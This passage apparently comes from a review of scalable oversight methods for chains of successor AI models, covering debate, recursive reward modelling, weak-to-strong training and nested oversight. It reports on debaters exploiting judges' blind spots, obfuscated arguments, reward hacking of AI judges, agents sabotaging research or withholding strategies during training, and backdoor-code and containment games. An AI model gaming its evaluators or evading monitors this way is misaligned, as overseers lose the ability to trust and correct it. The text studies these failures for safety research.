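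Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by giving the model more context. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chose the current move by a vote among those predictions. Success rose to 100%, 56% and 76% at the three lengths. On the 168-move puzzles, this took about 5.6 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with 1.3 million for voting alone. The hard moves also differed between models, so combining votes from different model families might correct some errors.

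Another option is to check each result and retry if it fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that retries alone cannot make a long task reliable. In their worst case, where no later step repairs an error, the error rate among accepted results must be no higher than about the risk budget divided by the number of steps, or 0.01% for a 1% budget and 100 steps. In their example, each check rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, and the system stops after 12 failed attempts at a step. It completes 100 steps correctly at least 95.6% of the time. Allowing more retries would prevent almost all the stops, but errors in accepted results would still ruin about 2% of tasks, twice the 1% budget.

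In all the puzzle experiments, researchers could check the answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the model's error rate and choose the required lead in advance. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model work through MD5, a standard function that turns a file into a short code, over 196 steps with voting on the arithmetic, and a computer can check the result bit by bit. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studied how voters' errors are correlated, using factual claims, school maths and short programs with known answers.

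Amplification is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Meyerson and colleagues say their method covers carrying out a known strategy, not finding one, although they report promising early results from a version that splits up multiplication problems by itself. To apply the results to a successor chain, a developer would have to measure shared errors on questions with known answers and argue that such errors are no more common on questions without them. The hard moves in Checkers Jumping make this difficult to argue, because the same model made almost no errors on most of the moves around them.

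## Using debate to check work the judge cannot follow

Splitting and voting worked in the puzzle experiments because researchers could check every move. When nobody can check the work directly, a developer can train a second AI system to attack it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two equally capable agents to play a game in *AI safety via debate*. Both agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie.

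The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If training makes honesty the winning strategy, the developer can later use an agent's first answer without holding a debate.

### One disputed step out of a thousand

Suppose an agent, Alice, argues in 1,000 steps that a proposed successor is safe, and step 620 is false. A judge who checked steps at random would have to check 990 for a 99% chance of finding the false one. If her critic, Bob, can find the error, he names step 620, and the judge checks only whether it follows from the steps before it. If the argument were sound, any step Bob named would be sound too, and he would lose. Irving and colleagues have the critic name the first flaw, so that he cannot move on to another step when the judge rejects his objection.

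The debaters don't have to show the judge the whole argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each turns one result into the next, Alice can state her result after step 500. If Bob agrees with it, the error must come later, and if he disagrees, it must be in the first 500 steps. Repeating this ten times narrows 1,000 steps to one, because each round halves the steps left and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An argument twice as long needs only one more round.

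The judge still has to evaluate a single step out of context. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### What the theorem about optimal play shows

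Irving and colleagues prove that debate can in principle settle much harder questions than a judge could alone. They treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. A judge that sees only an answer and the evidence for it can settle questions in NP, the class where every true claim has a short proof. With a debate of polynomial length, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

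The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a game. Alice is right exactly when she can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge accepts. For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. She gives a count for each half of the range, Bob says which count is wrong, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After a hundred rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

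"Optimal play" means both agents always make the best possible statement, which may take unlimited computing power. In the theorem, the designer can also choose a suitable judge for each problem, and that judge never makes a mistake, which is why Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They also didn't know whether ordinary training would come close to optimal play. For example, two honest agents that never meet lies might forget how to refute them, and one could then start lying and win for a while.

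Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer.

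### A debater can look for the judge's mistakes

A judge who is right about 99% of steps can still be led to reject a sound argument. Suppose the other 1% are scattered at random through the possible steps, and the judge gets them wrong every time. In a sound argument of 1,000 steps, about ten will look false to the judge. A dishonest Bob has to find only one of them, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%.

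| Steps the judge gets wrong | Chance of a wrong verdict on a random step | Chance that Bob has a winning step among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1.0% |

A dishonest Alice can likewise put her false step where the judge won't recognise it. The calculation assumes that the debater knows where the judge goes wrong, and many rounds of training against that judge would teach her this. In the digit experiment, the judge's errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9.

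A debater who chooses which steps the judge checks can exploit the judge's fixed mistakes, but gains nothing from momentary slips. As with amplification, voting doesn't remove fixed mistakes that all the judges share. A developer testing whether a judge is good enough should therefore measure its accuracy on steps selected by a determined opponent, not its average accuracy over all steps.

Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions one language model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. They guarantee that, whatever strategy the model uses, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, provided the person can bound, in every round, how often a check passes a false claim and how often they carry it out wrongly. For example, to test whether a conference schedule has no conflicts, the person can check one of its J requirements, chosen at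 random. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the model replies. Nobody has a comparable bound for a question such as whether a successor has harmful goals.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a perfect judge cannot help if Bob cannot say which step is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which no known method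 can do in a reasonable time. He therefore has to guess which claim is false, and Alice will probably win.

This is an obfuscated argument. The judge cannot tell it from a sound one, because in both cases Bob fails to find a flaw. Such arguments appeared without prompting in Barnes's experiments, so a developer should expect them to arise during training too.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making Alice write down every step. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs roughly T log T operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

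In the example with the large number, Alice's trick fails because she would have to write out a division for every possible factor, which is impossible. But the method requires a complete argument that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end, so it also excludes true claims that lack one. A successor that has learned from thousands of examples which designs are safe might be right without being able to write such an argument.

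Another version allows for human judgements that vary. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because she estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks the raters. The theorem requires that if every such estimate is off by at most x, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × x. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

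A single debate of this kind gives a weak guarantee, since an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time and a dishonest one at most 40%. To reduce a dishonest Alice's chance of winning to below 1%, the developer could run about 130 independent debates and take the majority result. The published protocol is far from practical, because even with K = 1 the judge draws about 20 million samples to settle one disputed estimate. A later computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The paper leaves open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

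### Estimating where a flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly. A human judge settles the last round.

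Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice challenges is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, he is off by about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot reliably fault, if he has somewhat more computing power than she does. If Bob dishonestly gives low probabilities to true subclaims, Alice can continue the dispute until it reaches a human judgement and win there. The possible rewards grow each round, so this final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

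But this also lets Bob defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting many parts of it, so the theorem requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the studies share their errors.

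By the union bound, ρ is never more than the number of subclaims. When every subclaim is essential, ρ equals that number, and the protocol saves nothing over checking the entire argument. The protocol works best when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim, so instability can make the developer lose useful answers but doesn't lead the protocol to accept false ones.

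The main guarantee is that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at an equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. For an error of at most 1%, ε can be at most 0.2%. The debaters must also know the answers to all the subclaims, and the arguments must be stable, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. With ε = 0.2%, ρ = 4 and d = 5, each condition may fail on only about one question in 2 million, and training must bring the agents' rewards equally close to the equilibrium.

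The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in a new version that appeared in July 2026. If a developer had relied on the original theorem at every step of a chain, every step would have shared the same flaw.

### Tests with human and AI judges

These theorems treat human judgement as the definition of a correct answer, so they don't cover a judge whom clever wording can mislead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early point meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each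 of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the accusation was true or false. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulating side, and those who did sided with it less often than the other participants (48% against 63%).

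The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. Rhetoric that was not screened like this might therefore have a smaller effect. However, training would select for successful rhetoric in much the same way, with many more attempts.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole difference. There were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the two that began with the true accusation may have been easier.

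*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It recorded people's beliefs before a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% afterwards (p = 0.028). The paper also claims the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but that rise, from 50.56% to 58.43%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). In any case, an accuracy of 58% is far too low for approving successors.

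People may also know, or guess, which answer the AI system prefers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Those questions matter most to a developer looking for a rare dangerous answer. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

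With AI judges, researchers can run enough debates to train on the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared three training setups, in which the judge saw an answer alone, an answer with a criticism, or an answer with a criticism and a reply. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn helped the verdicts stay accurate as training went on. Training with the weak judge and all three turns produced a model almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and two turns. The results suggest that how quickly a judge's accuracy declines during training may matter more than how accurate it is at the start, so testing the judge before training could be misleading.

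Sincere debaters may also have a natural advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argued more convincingly for positions they already favoured. But the questions were subjective, so nobody could measure whether the judges became more accurate, and a model can sincerely favour a false answer.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier experiments found gains from debate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when the debaters and the judge had much the same information. A successor chain is closer to the second situation, because a developer can give the judge every file and the successor will still understand more of what is in them.

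### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. Their sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The argument for safety has four claims:

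- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- That share stays small while the agent is in use.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The third claim depends on continued training. The agent's work will differ from its training questions, and the agent might have behaved well only while in training. The developer therefore continues to run debates on every answer and action during use, and regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. For the final paper, the developer holds several debates and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. A false paper could still pass if its flaw exploited a weakness that the judge has in every debate.

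The largest gap is in the first claim. An agent might deliberately avoid trying certain winning strategies, such as exposing a kind of flaw it wants to keep hidden, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The fourth claim restricts the sketch to harm that takes many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions per run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a single run is about 1 in 13 million. But if the agent can continue its sabotage from one run to the next, the chance of reaching ten within ten runs is 54%. An agent that wanted to cause harm could also behave perfectly for nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be 1%.

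If a single bad action is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm in one run is 63%. Adopting a successor with harmful goals is such an action, and retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead do safety research for later, more dangerous systems. The developer would still need another argument before adopting one of those systems.

### Error rates from one generation to the next

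The theorems about debate limit the error on a question, but none of them shows that this limit falls from one generation to the next, as it must to bound the total risk of an endless chain. In each generation, the developer has to train new debaters towards an equilibrium, and the theorems' assumptions have to hold for the new questions.

The bound in the safety case has the same limitation. If D is the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ the error rate that remains after training, the total loss over T decisions is at most proportional to

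D × (k√T + ε′T).

Even with no remaining error, the bound grows without limit as the number of decisions T increases. The average loss per decision falls, but only as fast as 1/√T, which is too slow for the total to stay finite.

The developer can require a smaller error at each generation, but this takes more debates or more computing power. With doubly-efficient debate, reducing a dishonest debater's chance of winning to 1% takes about 130 independent debates, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 550. With prover-estimator debate, the theorem's allowance for Bob's computing power grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error. If ε falls as 1/n² at generation n, that allowance grows as n⁴, so Bob may need 10,000 times as much computing power at generation 10 as at generation 1.

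Neither longer debates nor more of them would remove the mistakes a judge makes consistently. More capable debaters would probably be better at finding those mistakes, so the step risk could rise even as the debates became longer and more numerous. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate did best of the four oversight games that Engels and colleagues tested, but that its success rate also fell as the system under oversight became stronger.

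## Using trained evaluators to train stronger agents

Debaters become more capable with each generation, while the human judge stays much the same. Recursive reward modelling is meant to strengthen the judge too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people start with a task they can judge, train a reward model on their judgements and use its scores to train an agent. The agent then helps them judge a harder task, and they use their new judgements to train another reward model and agent, repeating the cycle. This is a kind of iterated amplification in which each new agent learns from scores instead of imitating answers.

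### One task at two levels

One of their examples is an agent that does academic research. Suppose a developer wants it to write papers on making AI systems safer, and most people would need weeks to judge such a paper without help.

At level 1, the developer trains a reviewer, A₁, to answer narrow questions about papers, such as whether an experiment made a fair comparison. People judge the reviews, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and A₁ learns to write reviews that score well.

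At level 2, the developer trains a researcher, A₂, to write whole papers. A₁ reviews each paper, and a person reads the reviews before deciding which of two papers is better. Another reward model learns from these decisions and scores A₂'s work. People make the final decision at both levels, but at level 2 they rely on reviews they may not have checked.

A₂ could then help people judge the designs that A₃ proposes for a successor model, perhaps by running experiments on the designs or arguing one side of a debate. Leike and colleagues expect people to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each level, leaving more of the details to agents they have come to trust.

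### Whether judging is easier than doing

The method can reach harder tasks only if judging a task is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained small language models to tell valid trips from invalid ones, which they learned to do without learning to find valid trips.

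The assumption fails for some tasks. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving one, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a case in which doing is easier. Anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure. Approving a successor may be similar, since a developer can easily build a harmless one, such as one that does nothing, but may struggle to tell whether an arbitrary successor is harmless.

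*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested AI judges on difficult mathematics. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent competition problems, and 29 models then judged the same work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72, but as a judge of whole solutions it scored 78% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Judging seems to have been easier for it than solving. Weaker judges approved almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 14% of incorrect ones, so training an agent against it would do little to discourage mistakes.

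*Variation in Verification* (2025) concludes that a model can reliably check answers to hard problems only if it is already fairly good at solving them. This is a difficulty for a method in which the judge's assistant is always one level behind the agent.

Assistants may do better if they only look for errors. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's flawed solutions. As it read more of the student's work, the share of its continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%, often because it reached the student's wrong answer instead. But between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, even on work where it could rarely recover the right answer. The researchers did not measure how many errors it missed, and a gate depends more on that number.

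### Covering everything that matters

People also have to split the evaluation into parts that the previous agent can handle. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the new agent may change it in an undesirable direction. If a task has 20 important aspects and people have a 99% chance of remembering each, independently, they have an 18% chance of leaving out at least one.

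Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would work. It found that models were better at judging individual answers than at writing complete lists of acceptable ones, and that they left answers out without warning. Having the same model sample more answers and check them did not fix the lists. Omissions in that study caused good work to be rejected, whereas a missing safety check would let bad work through.

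Training an agent to do tasks may not teach it to split them up. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports that splitting a task, solving the parts and evaluating the results each need their own training signal.

### Learning what people want

Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn people's intentions to "a sufficiently high accuracy", but they don't say how high. They also note that machine-learning models usually predict well only on inputs like those they were trained on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned an AI judge on a small sample until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 software repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

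Experiments can also overstate how much an AI assistant improves human judgement. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may have come from people giving their own answers when they knew them and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

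### Agents that exploit their reward model

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random noise.

In these terms, reward hacking raises the bias while the true quality stays the same or falls. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that learned to start every explanation with a stock preamble full of keywords the judge favoured.

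Leike and colleagues show the same effect in Atari games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it, the agent's predicted score rose while its real game score collapsed. They say such exploitation may be the greatest weakness of reward modelling and suggest that people keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a version of this remedy over four rounds. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 requests, and a much larger reward model compared the answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons and then trained the language model against it. Exploitation shrank over the rounds, and it shrank most when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some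 exploitation remained after four.

Restarting each round with the original language model gave the most reliable results. When each round continued from the latest model, the model exploited its reward model again in round two and never recovered. A successor chain that keeps building on its latest model could have the same problem. The experiment was easier than recursive reward modelling in one respect, because the stand-in for human judges was equally good in every round and did not depend on earlier agents.

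A loophole can also go unnoticed because the agents used in testing rarely try it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted any final answer that lacked the usual box around it. One model began to exploit this at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another, which the researchers had not seeded with the behaviour, produced five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge. A developer who tested the evaluator only with that model might conclude that the evaluator was sound, and a successor could then find the loophole. Reinforcement learning may itself make such exploitation more likely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning.

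### Errors that pass from one level to the next

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up. A₁'s mistakes might cause larger ones in A₂, or training might dampen them, for example by using several agents or teaching agents to look for mistakes. They suggest that if the build-up can be bounded, one could argue by induction that every level is aligned, because level 1 is aligned and each aligned level produces another. But induction needs every step to hold with certainty, and here each step has some chance of failing.

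A simple model shows what a bound would require. Let e_k be the chance that the evaluation at level k lets through an irreversible failure. Suppose each level inherits a share h of the previous level's error and adds a new error a, so that

e_k = h × e_(k−1) + a.

If h is one half and a is 0.2%, the error settles at 0.2%/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4%, whatever its starting value. At that error rate, the chain has a half-life of about 173 levels. The next table assumes that level 1 has only the new error.

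| Share inherited | New error per level | Error settles at | Half-life once settled | Levels within a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 346 levels | 5 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 173 levels | 3 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 34 levels | 2 |
| 120% | 0.2% | keeps growing | none | 2 |
| 50% | 0.25%, halving at each level | 0 | none | no limit |

Even a chain that inherits no errors is certain to fail eventually if every level adds a new error of 0.2%, so correcting inherited errors is not enough. Voting similarly cannot remove the errors that distillation adds. For a constant h below 1, the total error across all levels equals the sum of the new errors divided by 1 − h. At h = 0.5, the new errors must add up to no more than 0.5% to stay within the developer's budget. Each level would need a more complete list of checks, a more accurate reward model and fewer loopholes than the one before,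 even though it evaluates harder work.

The share of an evaluator's errors that an agent inherits also depends on the kind of error. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used different graders to train two small language models, over 814 runs, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a grader wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorised it, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

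Errors about a whole category spread much further. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One student, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 used in training. With a grader that rejected none of these twelve answers, the student later refused to name 31% of the other former-state capitals it had known. When the grader rejected four, the student refused 85%. In another set of runs, with a more lenient grader, rejecting all twelve raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

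The student's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges had the same doubt. A developer who measured inheritance on scattered errors might estimate h at 9% even as an error about one kind of danger grew from level to level.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same difference. Two sets of weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can reproduce the largest errors. If those ratios held at every level, errors would shrink in one chain and grow in the other.

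A student may learn better from a biased teacher by using it to estimate and correct the student's own errors instead of copying it. In the statistical models of *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), copying leaves an error that never falls below a fixed minimum, and the correction method can avoid this limit.

### Critics of critics

A person who cannot judge a piece of work might still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested three levels of critique with 32 people. On 64 school maths questions, accuracy was 66.3% for people working alone, 82.5% for those who compared two such answers, 90.6% for those who compared two critiques, and 93.8% for those at the third level.

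Part of this gain came from using more people's work. For about the same total effort as one third-level critique, a majority vote reached 85.9% with plain answers and 91.2% with second-level critiques. Third-level critiques beat the better of these votes by less than two questions out of 64.

When people judged AI-written answers and critiques instead, the third level was less useful. Wen and colleagues used two models and two subjects, and human accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four combinations. AI models that criticised their own work gained little. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, almost all of the error passed to the next level when both inputs were wrong. The model gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time when both answers it compared were wrong, and 1.6% and 1.3% of the time at the second and third levels when both critiques were wrong.

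Some developers already train models to evaluate evaluators. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) both train a second-level model on a limited set of human critiques, then use it to score the critiques that a reward model writes about other work. This extends scarce human criticism to more cases, but the second-level model can be wrong about cases unlike those in the human sample.

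### Several stages of training on weaker models' labels

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger student learns directly from a weaker teacher's answers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a chain in which each student became the next teacher. The chain began with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved 6.9% of a set of chess puzzles, and ended with a 14-billion-parameter model. At each stage, a small neural network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and the student trained only on the answers with the highest estimates.

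| Training method | Puzzles solved at 4 billion parameters | At 8 billion | At 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain without the filter | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Chain with the filter | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Direct training on the official answers | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Errors did not build up enough to cancel the gains. The last model in the filtered chain also did better than one of the same size trained on filtered answers from the smallest model, which solved 44.1%. The filter's choice of puzzles explained most of its advantage over the official answers. Many trusted moves that the database marked wrong were good alternatives, often stronger than the official move.

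However, the filter learned from puzzles with known answers, so the chain had an outside source of truth. The filter also worked worse when the type of task changed, and it favoured easier puzzles. A similar filter for safety judgements might therefore drop the rare, difficult cases that a developer most needs a successor to learn.

The filter's error rate is also far too high for irreversible decisions. In a separate test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose a cut-off meant to keep wrong labels below 10%, and only 16% of the teacher's answers passed it. A developer would need more examples with known answers to set a stricter cut-off, and nobody has a reliable set of these for questions such as whether a successor has harmful goals.

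## Choosing how many levels of overseer to use

A developer can move from a trusted weak model to a much stronger one in many small steps or a few large ones. Small steps make each new model easier to supervise, but each extra step adds a level of oversight that can fail. Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker language models supervise stronger ones and used the results to calculate the best number of levels.

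### Rating guards and their opponents

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, predict the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. A player rated E_A beats a player rated E_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Every further 400 points makes the odds ten times better, so winning 99% of the time takes a lead of about 800.

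Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a guard, the model that supervises, and an opponent that tries to get past it. They gave each model a general rating and, for each game, separate ratings as a guard and as an opponent. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For the game ratings, they had the models play each other many times and chose the ratings that best fit the wins and losses.

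They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model that can barely follow the rules plays badly, and a little more ability makes no difference. Past some threshold, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. It levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

They checked this with a counting game. Two players start with 21 tokens and take turns removing one to four, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after every turn. Once a model has found this rule, more intelligence doesn't improve its play. The results showed all three stages.

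### Results from four oversight games

The table shows what counted as a success for the guard in each game. The last column gives the estimated success rate of nested oversight, with the best number of levels for each game, when the target model's general rating is 400 points above the first guard's.

| Game | The guard succeeds if | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | the judge chooses the correct side | 51.7% |
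| Mafia | the villagers vote out the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | the reviewer flags the hidden fault, or the opponent fails to produce a working one | 10.0% |
| Wargames | a third model, acting as narrator, rules that the monitor has contained the AI | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, largely because a judge who tosses a coin picks the correct side half the time, while a guard that plays at random in the other games almost never wins. The best arrangement for debate adds only 1.7 percentage points to the 50% that a developer could get from a single level with a judge who ignores the arguments. None of the four results is close to the 99% that a developer with a 1% risk budget needs.

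Success falls further as the gap widens. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Engels and colleagues reported that success dropped quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In the later version, the success rate for debate levels off at about 50% instead.

The games also differed in whether guards or opponents gained more from general ability. Guards gained more in Mafia, debate and wargames. In debate, more capable judges were better at finding the correct side, while more capable debaters hardly performed better at all. In backdoor code, guards had higher ratings, but opponents gained more from general ability. More capable opponents produced a working fault more often, but their working faults were no more likely to escape the guard.

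### When many small steps beat one large one

Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill, both as a guard and as an opponent. Let G be the gap in general rating between the first guard and the target model, and let a be a guard's lead over an opponent of the same general ability. If the developer divides the gap into n equal steps, each guard faces an opponent that is G/n points more able, which reduces its lead to a − G/n. The chance that every level succeeds is then

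P(n) = [1 + 10^(−(a − G/n)/400)]^(−n).

The next table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Guard's lead at equal ability | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| 400 points | 9.1% | 25% | 33% | 27% | 9.3% |
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

With a lead of 400 points, a single guard facing the target directly is 400 points behind. With four levels, each guard is 200 points ahead, and all four succeed a third of the time. With 20 levels, each guard is 360 points ahead but still fails about 11% of the time, so all 20 succeed less often than all four do.

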